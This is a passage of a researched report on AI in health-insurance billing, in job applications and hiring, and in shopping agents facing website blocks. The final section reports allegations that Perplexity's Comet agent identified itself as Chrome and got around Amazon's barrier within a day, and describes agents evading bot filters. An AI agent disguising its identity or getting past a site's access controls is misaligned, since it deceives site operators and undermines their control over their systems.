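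The law often requires a medical professional to review each denial. Mello and colleagues worry that this protects patients less than it seems, because a reviewer who reads an AI summary of the file may already have an answer in mind. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so a doctor may not know what to object to.

### How each side responded

Insurers have reason to require prior authorisation, which may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, according to estimates in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). Hospitals describe their own AI as a defence against insurers' checks. The finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest listed American hospital chain, called it a response to "growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers".

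Providers' most widely used tool is the AI scribe, a language-model program that drafts the doctor's notes from the audio of a visit. Rotenstein (2026) found modest time savings in a study of several health systems, and mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* puts them at 16 minutes of documentation per eight-hour shift. Fuller notes also justify higher-paying billing codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, observe that vendors who once promised to save doctors time now also promote scribes as a source of revenue.

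Insurers responded with downcoding, which means lowering the codes on claims. In October 2025 Cigna began cutting many level 4 and level 5 visits by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. The American Hospital Association complains in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that such programmes often reduce payment without anyone reading the notes, and that insurers often reverse the cut on appeal. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI.

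Downcoding gives providers another reason to buy AI. An AI scribe can produce the fuller notes an insurer demands at almost no extra cost, whereas a doctor who types notes has to spend longer on each visit to earn the same fee.

Patients can also use AI to draft appeals, through services such as Claimable or free charitable tools. These could help many people, because few denials lead to an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans, patients and providers appeal 12% of prior authorisation denials, and insurers overturn 82% of those. Out of 1,000 denials, that makes 120 appeals and 98 reversals. People probably appeal the weakest denials first, so further appeals would succeed less often. But if software raised the number of appeals to 500, and half of the extra ones succeeded, insurers would reverse another 190 denials.

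Some tools use an insurer's past rulings to predict which appeals will succeed. Mello and colleagues point out that this can reward insurers for rejecting appeals. If an insurer rejects every appeal over a certain treatment, the software will advise against appealing, and the insurer will face fewer appeals.

### When each request gets cheaper

In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute held a private workshop for hospitals, insurers, developers, investors and federal officials. Several participants described "bot wars", in which a single request for prior authorisation generates more and more automated messages. One provider said the review queue kept growing because "Bots don't get tired of asking questions".

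The institute cites estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in all. If AI halves this to $35, the two sides save $35 on a request that still takes one round. But if the request now takes three rounds, their total spending rises from $70 to $105, even though managers on both sides can correctly report that AI has halved the cost of a round.

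Workshop participants didn't have to publish data, so their accounts don't show how common bot wars are. The institute found no evidence that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim once the cost of the software is included. Individual companies do report or expect large savings. HCA expects AI to save it $400 million in 2026, and UnitedHealth expects nearly $1 billion. Those figures don't count the work that one company's software creates for another.

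### How much more doctors bill

The institute also reports that at one hospital group that adopted a scribe, level 5 visits among established patients rose by 5%, level 4 visits by 7%, and revenue by $1,004 per provider per month. These figures come from a report on one vendor's product, Suki, and a vendor is likely to publicise its more successful customers.

Independent studies have found much smaller gains. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. They compared the change in adopters' billing with the change among their colleagues over the same period. Adopters billed 1.81 more "relative value units" a week, which American insurers use to price doctors' work. At Medicare's rates, that is $3,044 a year, or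 about $254 a month. Rotenstein's larger study found $167 a month. Private insurers' generally higher rates are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Most of the gain in San Francisco probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.8 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Higher billing per visit could explain the whole gain only if a physician had about 45 visits a week, several times the average in the study. The physicians chose whether to adopt, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

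### What the insurers found in hospital bills

The best-known evidence about hospital stays comes from an interested party. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) work with Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. Their paper, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, uses claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to study stays that a hospital can code as either complicated or uncomplicated. In the tenth of hospitals with the largest increases, the share coded as complicated rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the others it rose by 4.2 percentage points, to 55.4%.

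Wennberg and colleagues looked at anaemia from blood loss in women who had just given birth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. They take this as a sign that coding changed more than care did. They estimate that more intensive coding caused about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

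The comparison with transfusions is weaker than it looks. Hospitals where the diagnosis grew little recorded it in 8.2% of maternity stays and gave transfusions in 1.1%, so even there, most women with the diagnosis don't get a transfusion. The hospitals where the diagnosis grew fast also started well below the others, and about half of their increase only brought them up to the level already normal elsewhere.

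An audit gives stronger evidence of inflated codes. One hospital system had raised the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. An insurer had its own obstetrician check a set of cases, and fewer than 20% met the medical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients had the condition at the end of the two years, although it billed for nearly a quarter. But the insurer chose an extreme case and did the checking itself, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

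Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing and public announcements, without measuring which hospitals used it. They also cite earlier research that found the same upward drift between 2012 and 2016, before generative AI. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* makes a stronger claim, linking AI coding tools to about $663 million in inpatient spending. It also reports that one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced its use of AI, compared with 0.9% at others in the same state. That comparison proves little because it rests on a single hospital, which the association chose.

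The association has since raised its estimate to $942 million for 2023 to 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can identify from a single laboratory result. Hospitals replied that the analysis lacked context. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that makers of billing tools blame the billing system instead of AI.

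The parties seem to disagree less in private. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told the Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all accept that scribes increase coding intensity. They disagree about whether the higher codes are correct.

### Three explanations for higher bills

Higher billing codes could mean that providers are exaggerating, that they now record conditions they used to leave out, or that their patients are sicker.

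| Explanation | If independent doctors check the records | Care given | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated codes | Many diagnoses fail | Little change | Jumps when the software arrives, mainly in diagnoses that raise payment |
| Earlier under-recording | Diagnoses hold up | Little change | Jumps when the software arrives, then levels off, and includes diagnoses that don't affect payment |
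| Sicker patients | Diagnoses hold up | Increases | Rises gradually, with or without the software |

The American Hospital Association favours the third explanation. It points to an ageing population and to the move of simpler operations out of hospitals, which leaves hospitals with harder cases. Both trends are real, but the association's main figure, a 5% rise in the "case-mix index" from 2019 to 2024, can't show which explanation is right. Hospitals' own codes determine the index, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

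Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that had announced AI scribes. It leans towards the explanation that visits had previously been under-recorded. However, the study had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Its most useful point is that scribes leave a record of what doctor and patient said, so an auditor could check whether the visit justified the code.

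A good test would give scribes to some departments at random. Doctors who didn't know which departments had scribes would then compare a sample of records with recordings and laboratory results. Nobody has done this yet, but all three explanations probably hold to some degree. Inflated records best explain the rise at the hospital system that the insurer audited. Earlier under-recording may explain much of the rise at hospitals that started low. Sicker patients may explain part of the slow increase everywhere, but not a sudden jump in one diagnosis at a few hospitals.

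Even accurate codes can raise spending. Insurers and providers agreed on current prices when doctors left many conditions uncoded, so coding all of them makes the same care more expensive unless prices fall.

### Why insurers keep denying claims

League and colleagues used a Massachusetts database covering nearly all private insurers and found that insurers denied about 14% of billed services between 2013 and 2020, with little change from year to year. They ask why providers haven't learned to avoid sending claims that an insurer will reject, since denials cost both sides money.

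The first model has a single insurer and a single provider, much like the website and bot operator in an inspection game. The provider can give an expensive treatment to a patient who needs a cheap one, and the insurer can pay to audit the claim. The insurer audits just often enough that the provider gains nothing from overtreatment, so the share of expensive claims it audits equals the extra profit on the expensive treatment divided by that treatment's price. The share of expensive claims that are unjustified equals the cost of an audit divided by the same price.

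Suppose the expensive treatment costs $200 and earns $40 more profit than the cheap one, and an audit costs $10. The insurer audits 20% of expensive claims, and 5% are unjustified, so it denies 1% of expensive claims and no cheap ones. If AI cut the cost of an audit to $2, the insurer would still audit 20%, but only 1% would be unjustified and denials would fall to 0.2%. Automated review would therefore reduce both overtreatment and denials if no other factors mattered.

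In the Massachusetts data, by contrast, insurers denied the cheapest services about five times as often as the most expensive. More than a quarter of denials were for services that the same insurer refused over 80% of the time, so the provider could have predicted those denials.

League and colleagues attribute this to the number of insurers and their differing rules. Some insurers pay separately for a blood oxygen test, while others count it as part of the visit. A practice that bills dozens of insurers may find it cheaper to send them all the same kind of claim and accept some denials than to learn each insurer's rules. Services on which insurers' denial rates differed widely made up 55% of billed services but 69% of denials. When patients changed insurer, their denial rate rose by about 5 percentage points, partly because providers kept billing the old insurer.

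Many denials are thus coordination failures that software might prevent by tailoring each claim to the insurer's rules. Preventing them would benefit both sides. But the data end before AI scribes became widespread, and Holmgren and colleagues found no change in denials among doctors who adopted one.

### Whether the rise will stop by itself

Tim Noel, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, accepts that AI billing tools have raised costs but doesn't expect the pressure to last. In June 2026 he called it "a moment that we're in that will get to saturation", as Becker's reported in *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. This is plausible up to a point, because a hospital can add the same diagnosis to a stay only once, and at one of the systems Trilliant studied, 80% of new patients' visits were already billed at the top two levels in 2024.

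The claims data don't show saturation yet. In Wennberg and colleagues' figures, the complicated share of hospital stays was still rising in early 2025, at the fast-growing hospitals and the rest. Hospitals could also move on to other diagnoses after exhausting the first ones. Saturation would stop costs from rising further, but it wouldn't bring them back down unless insurers also cut their prices.

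Price cuts affect hospitals unequally. Suppose an insurer pays two hospitals for 100 stays each, at $10,000 for an uncomplicated stay and $15,000 for a complicated one. Each hospital records 40 complicated stays and receives $1.2 million. One then buys coding software and records 50, which raises its income by $50,000. The insurer cuts all its prices by about 2% to return total spending to its earlier level. The hospital with the software still receives about $24,000 more than it did originally, while the other receives about $24,000 less.

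| Hospital's income for the same care | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the software | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Only A has it, after the price cut | $1,224,000 | $1,176,000 |
| Both have it, after a further cut | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

Hospital B loses $24,000 without having changed anything, so it buys the software too. Both hospitals then have their original income and a new software bill, as in the arming dilemma. Dai and colleagues similarly expect the gains to fade as scribes become common and insurers respond. They think late adopters may miss the gains but still face the lower prices.

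Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, told Reuters that "no one's going to win" when bots are set against bots. This is compatible with Noel's prediction, because bills could level off while both sides keep paying for the software. But companies that sell the software do gain, and UnitedHealth is one of them. More than 100 health systems use its best-selling AI product, a coding tool for hospitals. UnitedHealth's own insurance arm blames this kind of software for higher costs.

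### Common criteria and shared data

Four large American insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of these. If such differences cause many denials, common rules should reduce denials, and League and colleagues think this could happen without restricting care.

In *AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (2026), Berenji and colleagues also propose making insurers pay for the complexity of their requirements. Each insurer would have to define exactly what data it needs, and software in the provider's records system would send that data once. The insurer would pay for the transfer and for every later change to its rules. At present an insurer can add a requirement and leave providers to do the work, so having to pay would give it a reason to ask for less. But insurers could still keep separate, secret rules, which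 would preserve much of the fragmentation.

Fully common criteria are harder to achieve because employers choose what their plans cover and outside companies own some of the medical guidelines. A single published rule would also be easier for coding software to satisfy on paper. But it would at least confine disputes to whether the patient really meets the rule, which an independent doctor could check.

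The federal rule CMS-0057-F requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some other publicly regulated plans to offer a standardised data connection from January 2027. A provider's software can use it to look up prior authorisation requirements, send a request and receive the decision. The rule also requires insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. It doesn't cover most employers' plans, but more than 50 insurers have voluntarily promised similar changes.

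Faster exchange can prevent denials over missing paperwork. UnitedHealth's pharmacy business reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic. These are the company's own figures for prescriptions, which may be simpler than surgery. The rule doesn't determine what insurers approve. If a doctor requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer's guideline supports 12, the software can show the disagreement during the visit, but someone still has to resolve it.

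### Paying for something other than codes

The Peterson Health Technology Institute considers payment policy the strongest remedy. In the short run, insurers could pay less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding levels suddenly rise. This resembles downcoding, but it would be fairer if the insurer published its test and reviewed a sample of records first. In the longer run, insurers could reset all prices to reflect how AI has changed the work. Amol Navathe, a professor of health policy, would go further and base payment for AI services on patients' outcomes instead of what the services cost to provide, according to Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026).

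A fixed payment per patient would remove the reward for billing a longer visit or an extra test, but hospitals and insurers would then gain by attracting healthy patients and avoiding sick ones. Medicare Advantage tries to prevent this by paying insurers more for members with more recorded diagnoses. This makes payment depend on codes again, and insurers have recorded more diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites an official estimate that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments, far more than the sums insurers attribute to hospitals' use of AI.

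Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulated hospitals that can respond to payment rules in several ways. When audits stopped the hospitals from inflating billing codes, the hospitals more than doubled their selection of easy patients. Better card security causes similar displacement when it pushes thieves towards deceiving customers. The simulation doesn't predict what real hospitals would do, but anyone who reforms payment should check whom hospitals turn away as well as how they bill. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to search for better payment rules. The best one eliminated inflated coding and halved the number of patients refused, while preserving most of the hospitals' funds.

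### Who pays

Patients pay part of a higher bill directly. If a visit moves up one billing level and costs $40 more, a patient who owes 20% of the bill pays an extra $8. The insurer pays the other $32 and can recover it through next year's premiums, which employers and staff share in most workplaces. Taxpayers bear much of the cost in public programmes. According to Fortune (2026), AI is the largest new cause of rising health costs, though not the largest overall.

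Small and rural hospitals are at particular risk because they are less likely to have the new tools, and across-the-board cuts reduce their income even though they never gained from those tools. League and colleagues also found that practices with less billing experience have more claims denied. Cheap software could narrow that gap if these practices can afford the staff to run it.

The harm a denial does to patients depends on when it comes. If an insurer denies a claim after treatment, the provider usually absorbs most of the loss, and patients suffer mainly from confusing letters and the fear of a bill. If it refuses prior authorisation, the patient may go without treatment while the two sides' software exchanges documents. None of the estimates of AI's effect on billing includes that delay.

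## Job applications and the loss of reliable signals

Like hospitals and insurers, job applicants and employers now use software to write and review the same documents. An insurer can check a claim against a patient's records, but part of what an employer learned from a cover letter was that the applicant had bothered to write it. Language models can remove that information even when nobody lies or hides anything.

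### Why a tailored letter was informative

Economists call such a letter a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain what employers learn from a person's education. A signal is informative if the people the receiver is looking for spend less effort or money sending it, or gain more from it, than other people do.

Suppose a letter tailored to the job is worth $20 to an applicant because it improves their prospects. A suitable applicant can write one in 15 minutes, while an unsuitable one needs an hour to work out what the job involves. If both value their time at $30 an hour, the letter costs the suitable applicant $7.50 and the unsuitable one $30, so only the suitable applicant writes it. Someone who badly wants the job will also spend longer on the letter than someone who is applying everywhere. An employer can therefore treat a tailored letter as evidence that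 the applicant is suitable or keen, even if it contains no useful facts.

Suppose two people apply for the same job, and a chatbot can write a cover letter in a minute, which costs each applicant 50 cents. Both applicants send a letter, and the employer can't tell them apart by their letters.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where people compete for short remote jobs by submitting a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications and about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform added its own tool that writes a proposal with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

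Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant understood its goal, and counted double. The other four covered skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal scored zero on the five job-specific criteria if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The total ranged from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

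| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Do higher scores predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

(A "better" proposal here scores one standard deviation higher. The later figures in the last three rows are for jobs posted after 26 March 2024.)

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to care about tailoring. The same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT's release, time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring.

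Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that AI-written applications "all start to look the same". On Freelancer.com, however, proposals' scores became more spread out. Employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they could no longer use this to predict who would do the job well.

### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market to estimate who gets the work when cover letters stop being informative, which these comparisons don't show. They fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT.

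Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. For a worker of ability a, effort e costs e²/(2 × exp(a)), so the same effort costs abler workers less. Workers add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. If two workers would gain equally from extra effort and one spends twice as long, the model implies that exp(a) is twice as high for that worker. Employers see the price, the proposal and a few facts such as the worker's reputation, and hire whoever seems the best value.

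Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals and worked out whom employers would hire from prices and visible facts alone.

| Workers | Change in hiring rate |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Top fifth by ability, highest costs | −24% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Bottom fifth by ability, highest costs | +39% |
| No previous jobs on the platform | −7% |
| High reputation | +2% |

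When employers can't judge ability, they rely more on price. This puts able workers at a disadvantage because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives. The average winning price falls by 5%. Workers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market, while employers gain slightly because the lower pay more than makes up for hiring weaker workers. The combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1%, so the main effect is on who gets the work.

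The model's assumptions partly determine the direction of this result. It estimates ability from effort on proposals, so the workers with high estimated ability are those who benefited most from proposals. These estimates did predict five-star ratings, which suggests that they measure something real. But the simulation also assumes that proposals become worthless and that nothing replaces them. In the real market, employers still gave some weight to a better proposal in 2024.

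### How employers on the platform responded

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform's tool using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else. Using the tool raised tailoring, measured by how closely a letter's keywords matched the job post, by 1.3 standard deviations. People who had previously written more generic letters improved most.

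The link between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer contacted the applicant weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own probably lost out too, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. The link between a worker's reputation score and being contacted strengthened by 22%, which helps people with a long record on the platform and makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

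Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion. This is reassuring but also consistent with the simulation, which predicts small changes in the totals and large changes in who gets hired. Neither study directly measures what happened to strong newcomers. They probably lose the most when letters stop being a reliable signal, because they had the most to gain from a good letter and have no track record to offer instead.

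Effort may still help applicants who use AI. Among users of the tool, spending one standard deviation more time editing the draft was associated with an increase in job offers equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate.

AI can also make some applicants easier to judge. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' judgments with the writers' known expertise. Access to ChatGPT made the judgments 4–9% less accurate overall. But it made them more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries, and it helped experts in this group more than non-experts. ChatGPT may let a skilled engineer with poor English describe expertise that a beginner doesn't have.

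### More applications and automated screeners

Employers now receive about 291 applications for each person they hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios (2026). AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since people also apply for more jobs when work is hard to find. But a tool that sends applications automatically costs about $20, Chait says, so applying for many jobs now takes little effort.

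Many employers respond with automated screening, which has its own biases. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, and had several language models produce their own versions. When the models screened the résumés, most of them strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

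An applicant could exploit this bias by guessing which model the employer uses. Any advantage gained this way would reflect the applicant's choice of chatbot, not their suitability for the job. Employers can reduce the bias by telling the screener to ignore who wrote the text or by having several models vote. In the study, these fixes cut it by 17% to 63%. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed.

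Employers could also try to detect AI-written letters, but Cui and colleagues describe the available detectors as unreliable. Even a perfect detector wouldn't bring back the old signal if suitable applicants use AI as much as unsuitable ones. Rejecting every AI-written letter would also remove the benefit that Cowgill and colleagues found for people writing in a second language.

Some employers have stopped accepting open applications. A hiring manager at an Indian startup told The Pragmatic Engineer that the company had closed its LinkedIn job postings because of the volume of weak and AI-tailored applications, and now used the site only to search for candidates. The employer no longer has to sort through those applications, but good candidates its recruiters don't find can no longer apply.

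### Interviews conducted by AI

AI also makes it cheap to interview far more people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the others. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be there after 30 days. The extra recruits were no less productive, which suggests that recruiters weren't just being more generous about interviews they hadn't conducted themselves. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. Recruiters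 nevertheless gave these interviews less weight, and a standardised language test more weight, than when a human had asked the questions, according to Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version of the paper.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared AI interviews with résumés. The researchers invited 4,323 applicants for technical jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. Some recruiters then saw the résumé and a report on the interview, while others saw only the résumé and its automated score. A hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had picked them, and passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The margin of error is wide, and two of the researchers work with the company that makes the interviewer. But the reports did reveal false claims. In a second experiment,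 about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that they couldn't demonstrate at all.

Three-quarters of the people invited in each experiment didn't complete the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Those who did were more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they had failed the interview. Aka and colleagues take this as a sign that the people who completed it were more motivated. The interview therefore restores some of the signal that cover letters used to give, since keen applicants are again more willing to spend the time.

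AI interviews put a new kind of social burden on applicants. Someone who applies for 100 jobs and gets a 35-minute AI interview for each would spend about 58 hours being interviewed. Human interviewers' time used to limit how many people an employer could invite, but inviting one more person to an AI interview costs the employer almost nothing.

Strong candidates may refuse recorded interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Requiring recorded answers, with no interviewer, cut the number who continued by 53%. It also deterred the most qualified applicants, and women more than men. A live online interview with a person cut the number by only 20%, though that group was small. Yet the AI's scores of the completed interviews predicted people's careers a year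 later at least twice as well as human scores or résumés did. An employer may therefore assess applicants more accurately but have a weaker pool to choose from.

### What could replace the letter

Past work is the obvious substitute, and employers on Freelancer.com already rely on it more. But in Galdin and Silbert's model, the visible facts about workers, including their reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. A record that shows exactly what someone has done might be more informative. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests that platforms could use AI to find workers who have completed the most similar jobs, though this would not help someone looking for a first job.

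Galdin also proposes short trials, in which an employer pays for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest. For a $110 job, trying three people instead of one would cost an extra $22. Employers in the model value one standard deviation of ability at $52. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three random applicants is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is worth about $44. Trials could therefore pay for themselves if they reveal ability well and don't take too much of the employer's time. They would be much harder to arrange for a permanent job that an applicant must leave another job to take.

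Matching agents could help by discouraging hopeless applications. LinkedIn says a tool that shows people how well they fit a job has cut poorly matched applications from its paying American users by 10% (Fortune, 2026), which is small compared with the growth in applications. Limiting applications is another option, but the limit has to be strict. Freelancer.com gave free members 6 bids and sold a plan with 100 for $8.95 a month, or about 9 cents a bid, which gave freelancers little reason to be selective.

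The best evidence that another signal can outperform the written application comes from AI interviews of junior candidates. Aka and colleagues used past data to predict who would pass a final interview with a person. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, a model using the résumé and other conventional information ranked them correctly 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For more senior candidates, it rose only from 78% to 86%. The AI interview improves predictions most for people with short records, who also have the most to lose when letters stop being informative.

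This advantage may shrink once applicants have agents for interviews too, such as software that listens to the questions and suggests answers. The company's reports already include an automated check for cheating. In-person tests are harder to cheat on this way, but they take up the employer's time as well as the applicant's. Employers can therefore offer them only to a shortlist, and they still need some way to choose who is on it.

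## Personal agents on websites that try to block them

Employers who get too many applications still want some of them, but some websites try to block all outside agents, even those sent by paying customers. Language model agents can now search a shop, fill a basket and pay, so their usefulness increasingly depends on whether websites let them in.

### From robots.txt to the user's own browser

According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), websites before 2024 dealt with automated visitors using robots.txt and filters. Robots.txt is a file that lists the pages a site wants automated visitors to leave alone. Nothing enforces it, but most operators of scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) respected it and still do. The filters check for signs of automation, such as the name a visiting program gives, the reputation of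 its network address, technical traces of a browser running without a screen, and requests that arrive faster than a person could click.

Some early AI agents ignored the request and hid the signs. Websites reported large increases in traffic, and publishers feared that AI companies were copying their work to train models. Many sites then treated all automated traffic as malicious, whether it came from a customer's shopping agent or a program copying the entire site.

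Developers next built agents that operate a browser as a person does. An agent working in the user's own browser has the user's network address and is often already logged in as the user, so to the site it looks like a returning customer on their usual computer. Pattison and colleagues say that agents can also avoid the mouse movements and scrolling that gave away older bots. Sites have added more checks that a visitor is human, such as Cloudflare's free Turnstile, but people soon find ways around each new check.

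As the technical barriers weakened, platforms turned to threats and contract terms. X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with this kind of automated access, and companies including Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict it in their terms. Pattison and colleagues call the result an "unstable de facto settlement", but it looks more like an arms race because both sides keep finding moves worth making.

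### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an optional language model agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a name that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser instead, according to a chronology by the legal technology company HaystackID.

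On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity got around the barrier within 24 hours by releasing an update. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a formal demand on 31 October. Perplexity responded with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

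Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customer accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information from them and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

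The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the case that Fradkin and Imas blame for letting platforms ban outside agents. Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, because customers had given permission but Amazon had not. Her injunction ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

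### Who accesses the site

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

The decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes. When a user asks the Assistant to buy something, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

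The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also read "access" as entering a computer system. Only the user's browser entered Amazon's system, so the user had accessed the site and Perplexity had not. The California claim failed for the same reason. *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

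According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity argued to the judges that the Assistant was like a browser feature that fills in the user's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed where the Assistant went, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Amazon's argument is a serious one because autofill doesn't choose which product to buy.

The judges were cautious partly because the CFAA is also a criminal law, and American courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make it a crime for customers to send an agent to their own accounts. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes civil liberties groups' concern that the interpretation would also deter journalists and researchers from using automated tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group,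 considers the ruling legally and technically correct.

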